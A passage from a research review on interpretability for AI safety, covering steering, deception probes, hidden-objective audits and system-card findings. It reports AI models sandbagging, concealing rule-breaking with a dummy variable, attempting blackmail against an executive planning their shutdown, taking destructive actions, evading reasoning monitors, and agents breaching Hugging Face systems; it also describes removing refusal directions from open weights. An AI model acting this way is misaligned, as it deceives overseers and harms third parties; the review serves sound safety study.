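Some factuality research aims to detect or reduce false statements. Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of individual neurons and identified a set associated with hallucination. To test whether these neurons caused hallucination, they reduced the neurons' activity while the model ran. The model hallucinated less, and its other abilities stayed broadly intact. Orgad and colleagues trained probes and found signs of hallucination in the activations even when the output showed none.

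A second kind of research edits the facts a model has stored. To find where a fact is stored, researchers corrupt the input so that the model can no longer answer a question, then restore the original activations one component at a time until it answers correctly again. This method pointed mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues then rewrote individual facts by changing the weights in those layers.

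Researchers have clear tests for whether an edit worked. The model should give the new answer, still write fluently, and answer unrelated questions as it did before. The last requirement, called locality, is the hardest to check because nobody can test every unrelated question. If someone edits a model to say that a country has a new president, its answer about who lives in the presidential palace should change, but its answer about the capital should not.

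### Steering refusal and other traits

Refusal is the best-known example of behaviour control. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely determines whether it refuses a request. Removing the direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues later removed only mistaken refusals and left proper ones in place. This is useful to companies whose chatbots refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a computer process.

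Other researchers retrain small parts of a model. Chen and colleagues traced sycophancy mostly to about 4% of a model's attention heads. Retraining only those heads reduced sycophancy and preserved the model's reasoning better than ordinary retraining did.

In 2025, a different team, also led by a Chen, automated the search for steering directions. A user describes a trait in plain language, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and the system produces a "persona vector" for it. Before any training took place, the team could also predict whether a dataset would make the model worse by measuring how far the data lay along the "evil" vector. That could help prevent a serious form of misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model malicious in general. This is one of the few cases where work on personality traits applies directly to a problem that worries people who study catastrophic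 risk.

### Why these problems attract papers

Wehner and colleagues offer several reasons why truthfulness, harmfulness and toxicity dominate steering research. These problems matter to companies that sell chatbots, they seem well suited to steering, and later researchers followed influential early papers that chose them. The last reason has little to do with how important the problems are. Researchers need to compare new steering methods with older ones, which were tested on truthfulness and toxicity.

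Labelled data matters at least as much. To find a direction for toxicity, a team needs toxic and harmless text, and both are easy to collect. So are true and false statements, and requests that a model should and shouldn't refuse. But Smith and colleagues pointed out that there are no confirmed examples of strategic deception to label.

Results are also easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues propose a minimal set of tests for interpretability methods, covering refusal, stored facts and mathematical reasoning. For refusal, a team measures how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often attacks succeed, then checks that it doesn't refuse harmless requests. For stored facts, the team measures how many edits work and whether other facts survive. Public benchmarks exist for all of these measurements, so a team can learn within days whether an idea works. Zhang and colleagues propose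 no test for deception, probably because nobody could agree on what a good score would be.

Limits on computing power also favour small models. Tracing a behaviour to individual components means running a model repeatedly with different parts altered, and Zhang and colleagues report that this takes a prohibitive amount of compute beyond about 100 billion parameters. A university group can study refusal in a model with 4 billion parameters, because models that small already refuse requests, but it would have more trouble finding a model of that size that schemes.

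Published results probably overstate how well steering works. Of the 85 steering experiments in the table above, 83 succeeded. Wehner and colleagues count any significant improvement over the unsteered model as a success, and they warn that failed experiments are less likely to be published. Across all the papers they reviewed on high-level behaviours, including less popular ones, they found 56 successes and 8 failures. Researchers may favour the popular problems partly because steering works on them.

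### Whether the techniques carry over to misuse

The argument for working on easy problems is that the techniques will later help with hard ones. This is most plausible for catastrophic misuse. Google DeepMind reports that probes for misuse already work well on its frontier models, and the task resembles detecting toxicity in most important ways. Experts can identify hazardous requests, so labelled examples exist. Users may try to fool the monitor, but the model has no incentive to do so.

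Research on refusal gives another reason for optimism. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the signal that makes a model refuse without changing its internal representation of the request as harmful. A probe that reads this representation could detect the harmful request even when the jailbreak works. It would not catch every attack, since other jailbreaks may change the representation too.

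If a student and someone planning an attack type exactly the same question about a virus after the same conversation, the model's activations are the same. Better training therefore won't enable a probe to distinguish between them. A probe can detect that the subject is dangerous, but the text often contains no sign of the user's intention. A company would still need to use information from outside the model to decide who may ask such questions.

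Behaviour control also makes misuse easier. If one direction governs refusal, anyone who has downloaded the model can remove that direction. Zhou and colleagues showed that disabling a few attention heads greatly weakened a model's safeguards while changing a negligible fraction of its parameters. Lee and colleagues list defences against such attacks as an open problem. These papers clearly bear on catastrophic misuse, but they may mainly have shown so far how little protection refusal training offers once the weights are public.

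### Steering a model that recognises tests

The experiment described earlier is the best example of a behaviour-control technique applied to a problem closely connected to deception. Anthropic stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, and some of its misbehaviour came back. The technique carried over in the sense that the steering method was the same one ordinarily used for tone or refusal.

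It carried over partly because the researchers could observe the result. They already had tests that defined misbehaviour, so they could see its rate rise without having to establish the model's goals or whether it had been concealing anything. A model that behaves better when it detects a test might be scheming, or it might just have learned to answer test-like prompts carefully.

The experiment also depends on the vector working as intended, and other research gives reasons to check. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the other 66. Of the 4,422 possible pairs, between 949 and 1,365 showed statistically significant side effects, depending on the model, which is more than a fifth even at the lowest count. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give some odd examples, including a vector for joy that made a model less careful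 about privacy. A vector meant to suppress the recognition of tests might likewise make a model more reckless, and the misbehaviour would then return for a reason unrelated to tests. One way to check is to steer with random directions of the same strength and see whether the model misbehaves as much.

Worse, a vector may do the reverse of what researchers intend. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a direction can be good at detecting a concept and yet suppress that concept when added to the activations. Researchers would notice this at once with refusal, because the model would start complying when it should refuse. The error would be harder to notice with test recognition. If a company tried to suppress test recognition and strengthened it by mistake, the model would behave better on the tests, and the company might conclude that it was safe. This concern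 does not apply to Anthropic's result, because misbehaviour increased. A future experiment in which behaviour stayed the same or improved would be much harder to trust.

### Failures outside the training conditions

Attempts to steer behaviours closer to loss of control have had mixed results. The survey by Wehner and colleagues cites successful experiments on models' stated desire for power, wealth and survival. But these experiments changed what models said, which may differ from what they would do. Several teams have steered sycophancy, while two others failed to reproduce the effect. The survey also cites a failed attempt by Clymer and colleagues to uncover and steer deception. One failure proves little, especially as negative results rarely get published, but it gives some reason to doubt that methods for truthfulness extend to deception.

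Researchers can't yet predict which behaviours will respond to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether steering works better when the activations for positive and negative examples of a behaviour are further apart. Across 50 behaviours, the distance explained about 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. The only reliable way to find out was to steer the model and look at the result. This is easy for sarcasm but impossible for a goal that the model conceals, because nobody knows what the output should look like after steering.

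Probes have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues describe poor generalisation across tasks and datasets as a known problem, which researchers have partly solved by training on more varied data. The truthfulness probes described earlier follow this pattern. A team working on hallucination or misuse can collect examples to fill the gaps it finds, but nobody has the missing examples of strategic deception. Naseem adds that lie detectors struggle when a model has been trained to evade them, a difficulty that doesn't arise in research on honest mistakes.

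Any transfer from easy problems to hard ones is therefore likely to be uneven. General skills, such as fitting a probe or running a control, apply to any threat, but a particular probe or vector carries over only as far as researchers can test it. Such tests are possible for misuse and partly possible for a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, but they are mostly impossible for hidden goals unless researchers plant the goals themselves.

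Steering research also relies on assumptions that would rule out the hardest cases. The steering entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Inference-time* (2025), lists the assumptions under which the approach would make AI safe. These include that models develop no objectives of their own during training and that "zero-shot deception is hard", which roughly means that a model could not deceive people well without practice. The entry gives the approach's target as the "average case". The shortage of work on deception matters less if these assumptions hold, because steering may then be enough. If they are wrong, more papers on toxicity will give very little guidance on what to do.

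## How closely does work on deception and hidden goals match the threat?

Papers with "deception" in the title may test something other than strategic deception, partly because researchers use the word in different ways. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception by its effects, whether or not the system meant to mislead anyone. Under that definition, an AI system deceives people if its signals lead them to a false belief and they then act in a way that benefits the system, so a chatbot that flatters its users could qualify.

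Five questions help to show how close an experiment comes to the threat:

- Did the model choose to lie, or did researchers tell it to?
- Did the model's goal arise in ordinary training, or did researchers plant it?
- How capable was the model?
- Could the model have known about the detector and adapted to it?
- Did the interpretability tool do better than questioning the model or reading its outputs?

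An experiment can be useful even if it is unrealistic in some of these ways. For example, planting a goal in a model lets researchers check whether an auditor found the right one. But comparing interpretability methods with simply questioning the model matters however realistic the model is, because a company that can get the truth by asking doesn't need to examine the model's internals.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

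The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and trained a probe on its activations as it made statements about the world. They then tested the probe on scenarios that give the model a reason to mislead someone, including the insider-trading scenario described earlier.

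The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The team still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

These results are strong, but the model lied in the training data because researchers had told it to. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, so-called deception probes are often trained to detect lies. Such a probe may detect a false statement but not any purpose behind it.

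Smith and colleagues also doubt that the trading scenario shows strategic deception. The prompt gives the model an elaborate persona, a trading bot called Alpha, and the model may be playing a dishonest character without trying to fool anyone, as an actor does on stage.

The researchers found clearer signs of play-acting in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own ramrod-straight posture before assuring the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as a lie. But when the researchers asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI safety or machine learning, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

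Prompts can also change what a model believes, and a false statement that reflects the new belief isn't a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, one request to stop role-playing nearly always got the model to return to its real identity.

Sometimes the model may just be following instructions badly. In an early version of another test, the user asks a question about viruses, says that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably have hidden that aim.

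One way to distinguish strategic lying from role-play or a learned reflex is to change what the listener seems to believe and see whether the lie changes. A strategic liar should drop a story that its listener has obviously seen through, while a model doing either of the others may keep telling it. This test takes much more work than collecting false statements, but without it a high AUROC doesn't show what the probe detected.

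### Wider tests of deception probes

Later research has made the probes more reliable on the kinds of lies that researchers can produce. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that ordinary probes fail when the style of the text changes. Training the probes on a wider range of styles raised their average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles not in the training data. So the failure came from narrow training data, as it did with the truthfulness probes.

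Researchers may also need to know what type of deception to expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of training data or layer. Picking the best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. Matching could still help a bank that worries about one type of lie from its chatbot. It is less helpful against a scheming model, since nobody knows in advance what the model will lie about.

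*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a useful check on whether a failed probe missed information that was in the activations. For each test set, the researchers train a new probe on one half and test it on the other.

*AgentDecept* (2026) studies agents that use tools under pressure, rather than conversations. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% threshold, it detected only 18.9%. Even the 1% threshold could produce too many false alarms in practice. If false alarms are independent, an innocent agent that takes 50 turns has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once.

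This experiment also differs from usual probing, where the probe reads the activations of the model being monitored. Here the agent was Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore couldn't detect anything that Gemini had kept out of the transcript. This method takes little compute and may be a good way to read outputs, but it doesn't test whether a model's own internals reveal what it is hiding.

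### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

The standard experiment on hidden goals is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers made up 52 errors for reward models, which are separate AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed error was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers used documents describing the errors to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that they were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

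The resulting model also exploited errors that its training text had only described. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. This is better evidence of a goal than a response to a single trigger word would be. They also trained the model never to reveal why it behaved this way.

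Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three could also search a sample of the training data, while the fourth had no access to the data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data succeeded.

The teams succeeded by finding the very small part of the training data that described the errors. The fastest team was a single researcher, who took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which sparse autoencoder features activated, and searched those features for one that also activated on text about reward-model errors.

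Anthropic later ran an ordinary semantic search over the same training data, using the same sentence as the query, and the search found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents both discussed AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so searching for similar text was enough.

On a different task, the autoencoder did better than the simpler method of searching the data. When an auditor wants to know why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching for the recipe finds only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors, and turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

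Other methods also got information out of the model. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer with a fake private note, it sometimes continued by mentioning that it should avoid talking about reward models. It revealed more when researchers made it write the user's side of the conversation, because they had trained it to keep the secret only as the assistant.

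The audit comes fairly close to the threat in one respect, since the model pursued an objective in new situations and concealed it, but it differs in most others. The researchers planted the objective, the model was small even for its time, and it had no known way to adapt to the autoencoder. A real hidden goal may also have no set of documents that explains it. Anthropic concluded that the work doesn't show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

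### Do the tools beat asking questions?

A single model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The behaviours range from ones that would be alarming in a real system, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, to mild ones, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on.

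The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper model that wrote many varied pieces of text for the audited model to complete, which requires no access to the model's internals. Adding this helper raised the success rate to 58.0%.

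The interpretability tools did worse. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the auditor's success was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Overall, steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, so the auditor wasted effort on false leads.

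Sparse autoencoders did help with some models. In one that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 for chat alone. But two of the methods that used a helper model found it in 15.

These poor results are partly due to the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of the same tools. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of 2026, so these results may understate the value of interpretability.

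The results also depend on whether the models explain their own behaviour truthfully. *Pando* (2026) compares models that give true explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, prompting did as well as any interpretability method, or better. Attribution methods gave an advantage when explanations were missing or false. A model with a hidden goal would probably give false explanations, so an experiment on models that explain themselves truthfully will make interpretability look less useful than it may be for models with hidden goals.

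*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this with an audit of planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor found it by prompting alone (correlation 0.79). The design of such a benchmark therefore partly determines which tools perform best on it.

### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had two teams of three or four people compete to test whether anyone could detect a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

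The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to try to confuse the blue team's detectors. The blue team then had 160 working hours to identify the sandbagging models.

The team classified only one of the five models correctly. They correctly suspected Oak, but wrongly cleared Cedar and accused all three harmless models. One of the harmless models was a small model whose only change was extra layers that did nothing. The team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected a model with that many layers to do better.

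The red team trained a model called Cedar to copy a weaker model's answers, so its transcripts looked innocent, and neither reading them nor prompting the model exposed it. The blue team's probes, trained by a recipe much like Apollo's, correctly gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can detect deception better than reading outputs can.

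But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes failed on Oak and also fired on double negatives, and the team couldn't establish what they were responding to. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, except in noughts and crosses, where the probes tended to show more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. A company would find it hard to delay a product on such evidence.

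The blue team then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models. Training on one correct worked example restored Cedar's hidden abilities, and the team's score rose to two out of five. After the game, the researchers found that the same method would have exposed Oak. Training was therefore more effective than interpretability, although it sometimes improved harmless models too, which made them look as if they had been hiding abilities.

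Taylor and colleagues are careful about what this proves. Both sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Apollo and Sheshadri and colleagues used, so much of the evidence on deception comes from one model. Their sandbagging also depended on a password rather than on the strategy that makes sandbagging dangerous. A model that worked out when to underperform might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about the decision, or harder, because it could resist retraining. The red team, not the models, knew about probes and planned around them.

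### Known answers and natural examples

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they have a known answer to check their findings against. Anthropic could grade its four teams because it knew the model's objective, and Taylor and colleagues could use the password to prove that Cedar was underperforming. Researchers could not grade an audit of a model without planted behaviours this way, because they would not know what there was to find.

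Smith and colleagues reply that knowing how researchers trained a model is different from knowing why it acts as it does. Training on examples of lying may teach a model to lie by reflex. Training on documents about a fictional world only sometimes makes a model believe them, and researchers have to test for that belief much as they would in any other model. Asking the model doesn't work if they have also trained it to hide the belief.

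Whether planted cases are enough evidence depends on the claim. They can show that an auditor can recover a behaviour that someone put into a model, but not that a lie detector responds to strategic deception, because it's unclear whether the planted deception is strategic. The objective that Anthropic planted is easier to defend than most because the model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit.

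Planted cases may also be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. Minder and colleagues had shown this by comparing a model's activations before and after such training. When they steered the model with the difference, it produced text resembling the training data, even on unrelated prompts. A goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might leave no such trace.

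It is hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive when no one has told it to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that summarises loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. Without being told to, the model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor missed the bias. Smith and colleagues still can't say whether the model was hiding anything or had just acquired a habit of harsh wording.

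A model's written reasoning can settle some cases, since a written plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt. But a collection of such cases would have a serious gap, because it would count any deception the model didn't write down as honest. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. They accept that current models may not deceive anyone strategically in natural settings, in which case there are no natural examples to collect yet.

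### Interpretability in system cards

Some evidence about natural behaviour comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. These cover the most capable models available, and nobody has planted the behaviour being studied. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an estimate of how often the model recognises a test without saying so, and a comparison of its internals with those of another model.

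Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which selected features were among the strongest 1%. The flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation, getting around security, and rule-breaking while features for guilt were active. Such a threshold will flag transcripts even from a perfectly honest model, so people have to read them to find out whether anything is wrong. It also can't show that the other 99% are clean. The system card lists two cases of covering up wrongdoing, one of which involved access to the correct answer to a task.

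*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, retells a case in which a model used macros in a task where it wasn't supposed to. The model also added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, that did nothing. Its written reasoning contained no sign of a trick. Anthropic then used an activation verbaliser, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words, which described the activations at that point as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

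This is the published case closest to the threat. The model was highly capable, no one had told it to mislead anybody, and its activations seemed to contain something that its reasoning left out. But the evidence of intent is weaker than it looks, because the verbaliser is itself a language model. When it processes the activations for such an odd variable, it could infer what the variable was for even if the first model had not represented that purpose. A human reviewer might draw the same conclusion from the code alone.

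Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents one way to check such descriptions, in which another copy of the model tries to rebuild the original activation from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description is judged to be. This guards against pure invention, but a description could include enough true detail for a good reconstruction and still be wrong about the motive. The summary of the Mythos Preview card says the verbaliser may make things up, and Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur at many points in a text.

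Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 uses interpretability to distinguish recklessness from confusion. The model sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and the card reports that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time, so clearer instructions may not prevent them. Interpretability helps explain these failures, but Anthropic did not find them that way, and it based its overall comparison of Mythos 5 with earlier models on behavioural tests.

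*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, by an outside critic, makes a related complaint about a different model. It argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, that monitoring written reasoning misses thoughts the model never writes down, and that most of the evaluators are models from the same family. Interpretability could help with the first two problems but may share the third, since the verbaliser is a copy of the model under investigation.

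Companies increasingly want evidence that doesn't depend on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors of written reasoning when testers told them to, and OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond such reasoning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, wrote in September 2026 that audits were "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Neither statement shows that such techniques already work.

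### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this.

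Nobody deliberately planted the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The breach is therefore the kind of natural case that deception researchers have lacked, although it isn't clear that the agents were trying to deceive anyone.

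The public investigations mainly examined what the agents did and wrote. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report quotes the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains almost none of it, an omission criticized in the LessWrong review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. The lessons in OpenAI's report include making security controls robust and independent of one another.

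No one seems to have publicly reported examining the agents' activations. If that is right, interpretability research has so far not changed the public explanation of the most serious case available to study.

OpenAI could still do this work. A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it processes, so the company could recreate them from saved transcripts. It could then check whether the agents represented their actions as forbidden, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It could also run existing deception probes on transcripts from before the attack to see whether the probes would have raised an alarm. If the agents discussed their plans openly, a monitor that read their messages might have done as well. The comparison would be worth publishing whichever method did better.

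### Levels of contact

The table applies the four levels of contact introduced earlier. Nearly all the experiments are stand-in tests, and the few observations that go further are single cases or brief findings from a developer's own report. Some placements are debatable, especially for the system cards, where the model's motive is uncertain.

| Study | Main gap between the study and the threat | Level of contact |
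|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's deception probes | Researchers instructed the training lies, and some tests may be role-play | Tested on a stand-in |
| Kumar | Tests changes of style, which need not involve a goal | Tested on a stand-in |
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Works best when researchers know the type of deception in advance | Tested on a stand-in |
| *AgentDecept* | The probe used a different model's activations | Tested on a stand-in |
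| Anthropic's hidden-objective audit | Researchers planted the objective in a small model | Tested on a stand-in |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted behaviours, many of them mild | Tested on a stand-in |
| *Pando* and *How to train your model organism* | Planted behaviours in purpose-built models | Tested on a stand-in |
| Taylor and colleagues | A password replaces the model's own strategy | Tested on a stand-in |
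| Claude Mythos Preview, unused variable | One case, aimed at an automated checker, with uncertain intent | Partly under the threat's conditions |
| Claude Mythos 5, awareness of rule-breaking | Shows awareness of wrongdoing, which is not the same as deception | Partly under the threat's conditions |
| Hugging Face investigations | No published examination of the models' internals | None, as interpretability research |

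## What interpretability work exists on reasoning that people cannot follow?

Researchers can grade an audit for hidden goals because they planted the goal themselves, but they can't plant knowledge that no human has. If a model recognised a danger in a new drug, and no chemist understood that danger, nobody could label examples of it to train a probe. An explanation in plain English might not help either, because no one could tell whether it was correct or plausible but false.

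The lack of confirmed examples of deception is a milder version of this problem, because investigators who knew all the facts about a lie, including the model's motive, would recognise it as deception. If a model's reasoning were superhuman, they could have all the facts and still be unable to judge it.

Much of the research that seems relevant is about reasoning that people could follow if the model wrote it down, which is an easier problem.

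### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model's latent knowledge is information it contains but doesn't output. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem of getting a model to output this information when people can't check it.

GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the centre's standard example. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then use a planning program to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. To predict the footage correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering, and in that sense it knows about the tampering. The developers want to train the model to report it.

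The obvious method, rewarding the model for answers that people judge correct, rewards wrong answers when the footage fools those people too. A model that always gave the answer a person watching the footage would believe could then score better in training than a model that told the truth. Similarly, a probe that researchers fit to human labels may learn to detect what looks safe to a person rather than what is safe, because the labels don't distinguish the two.

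Training only on cases that people can judge might not solve this, since truthfulness probes didn't always carry over to unfamiliar kinds of lying.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

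They needed no labels for these ideas. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks one. The researchers recorded its activations along the line it chose and along lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that separated the two at every step. In the simplest case, they found the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same depth in the chosen and rejected lines. They first tried the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors ordered unseen examples correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, and 76% of the time for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

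The search produced far more vectors than anyone could study, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach and that seemed new. To test whether they could teach a concept, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They then checked whether this version chose AlphaZero's move more often in other such positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild a concept's vector more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

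Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages below come from the study, and the puzzle counts are inferred from them and the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Likely number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, out of 12 |
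| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, out of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, out of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, out of 16 |

All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but the smallest gain was probably a single puzzle. Together they went from about 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concept. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Players often mentioned that move in their comments but then played a different one, which counted as wrong.

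The players' comments suggest that some of the ideas were unfamiliar. In one position, a grandmaster called AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn sheltering its own king "not natural". That player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

This is good evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman system's internals without knowing in advance what they are looking for, but much weaker evidence that they could supervise such a system. Because of the teaching filter, the study provides little evidence about knowledge that a weaker player couldn't learn, which would be the hardest to supervise. Also, the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a move is bad.

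### Unspoken words in language models

Schut and colleagues observe that most interpretability research looks only at knowledge that people and machines share. The main recent work on unspoken reasoning in language models also looks only at shared knowledge.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines several of Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens has a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that token, now or later. To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes to a layer's activations affect the final layer, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. The lens ranks tokens by roughly W × J × h, where h is an activation, J is the matrix of average effects, and W is the matrix that turns the model's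 final layer into token scores.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with that for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

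The swaps are a strong test because they show that the model uses the word it represents internally. But the researchers could choose a replacement only because they knew the intermediate step, and could recognise success only because they knew how many legs an ant has.

The lens also picked up reasoning that matters for safety. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 had the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "leverage" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". In 3% of runs, down from 71%, the model wrote that it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This result is relevant to deception but not to superhuman cognition, because people can understand blackmail.

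A model could have a concept that has no word, and the lens could at best show it as a list of related words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) can express concepts as phrases as well as single tokens, but it is still limited to phrases that people could write.

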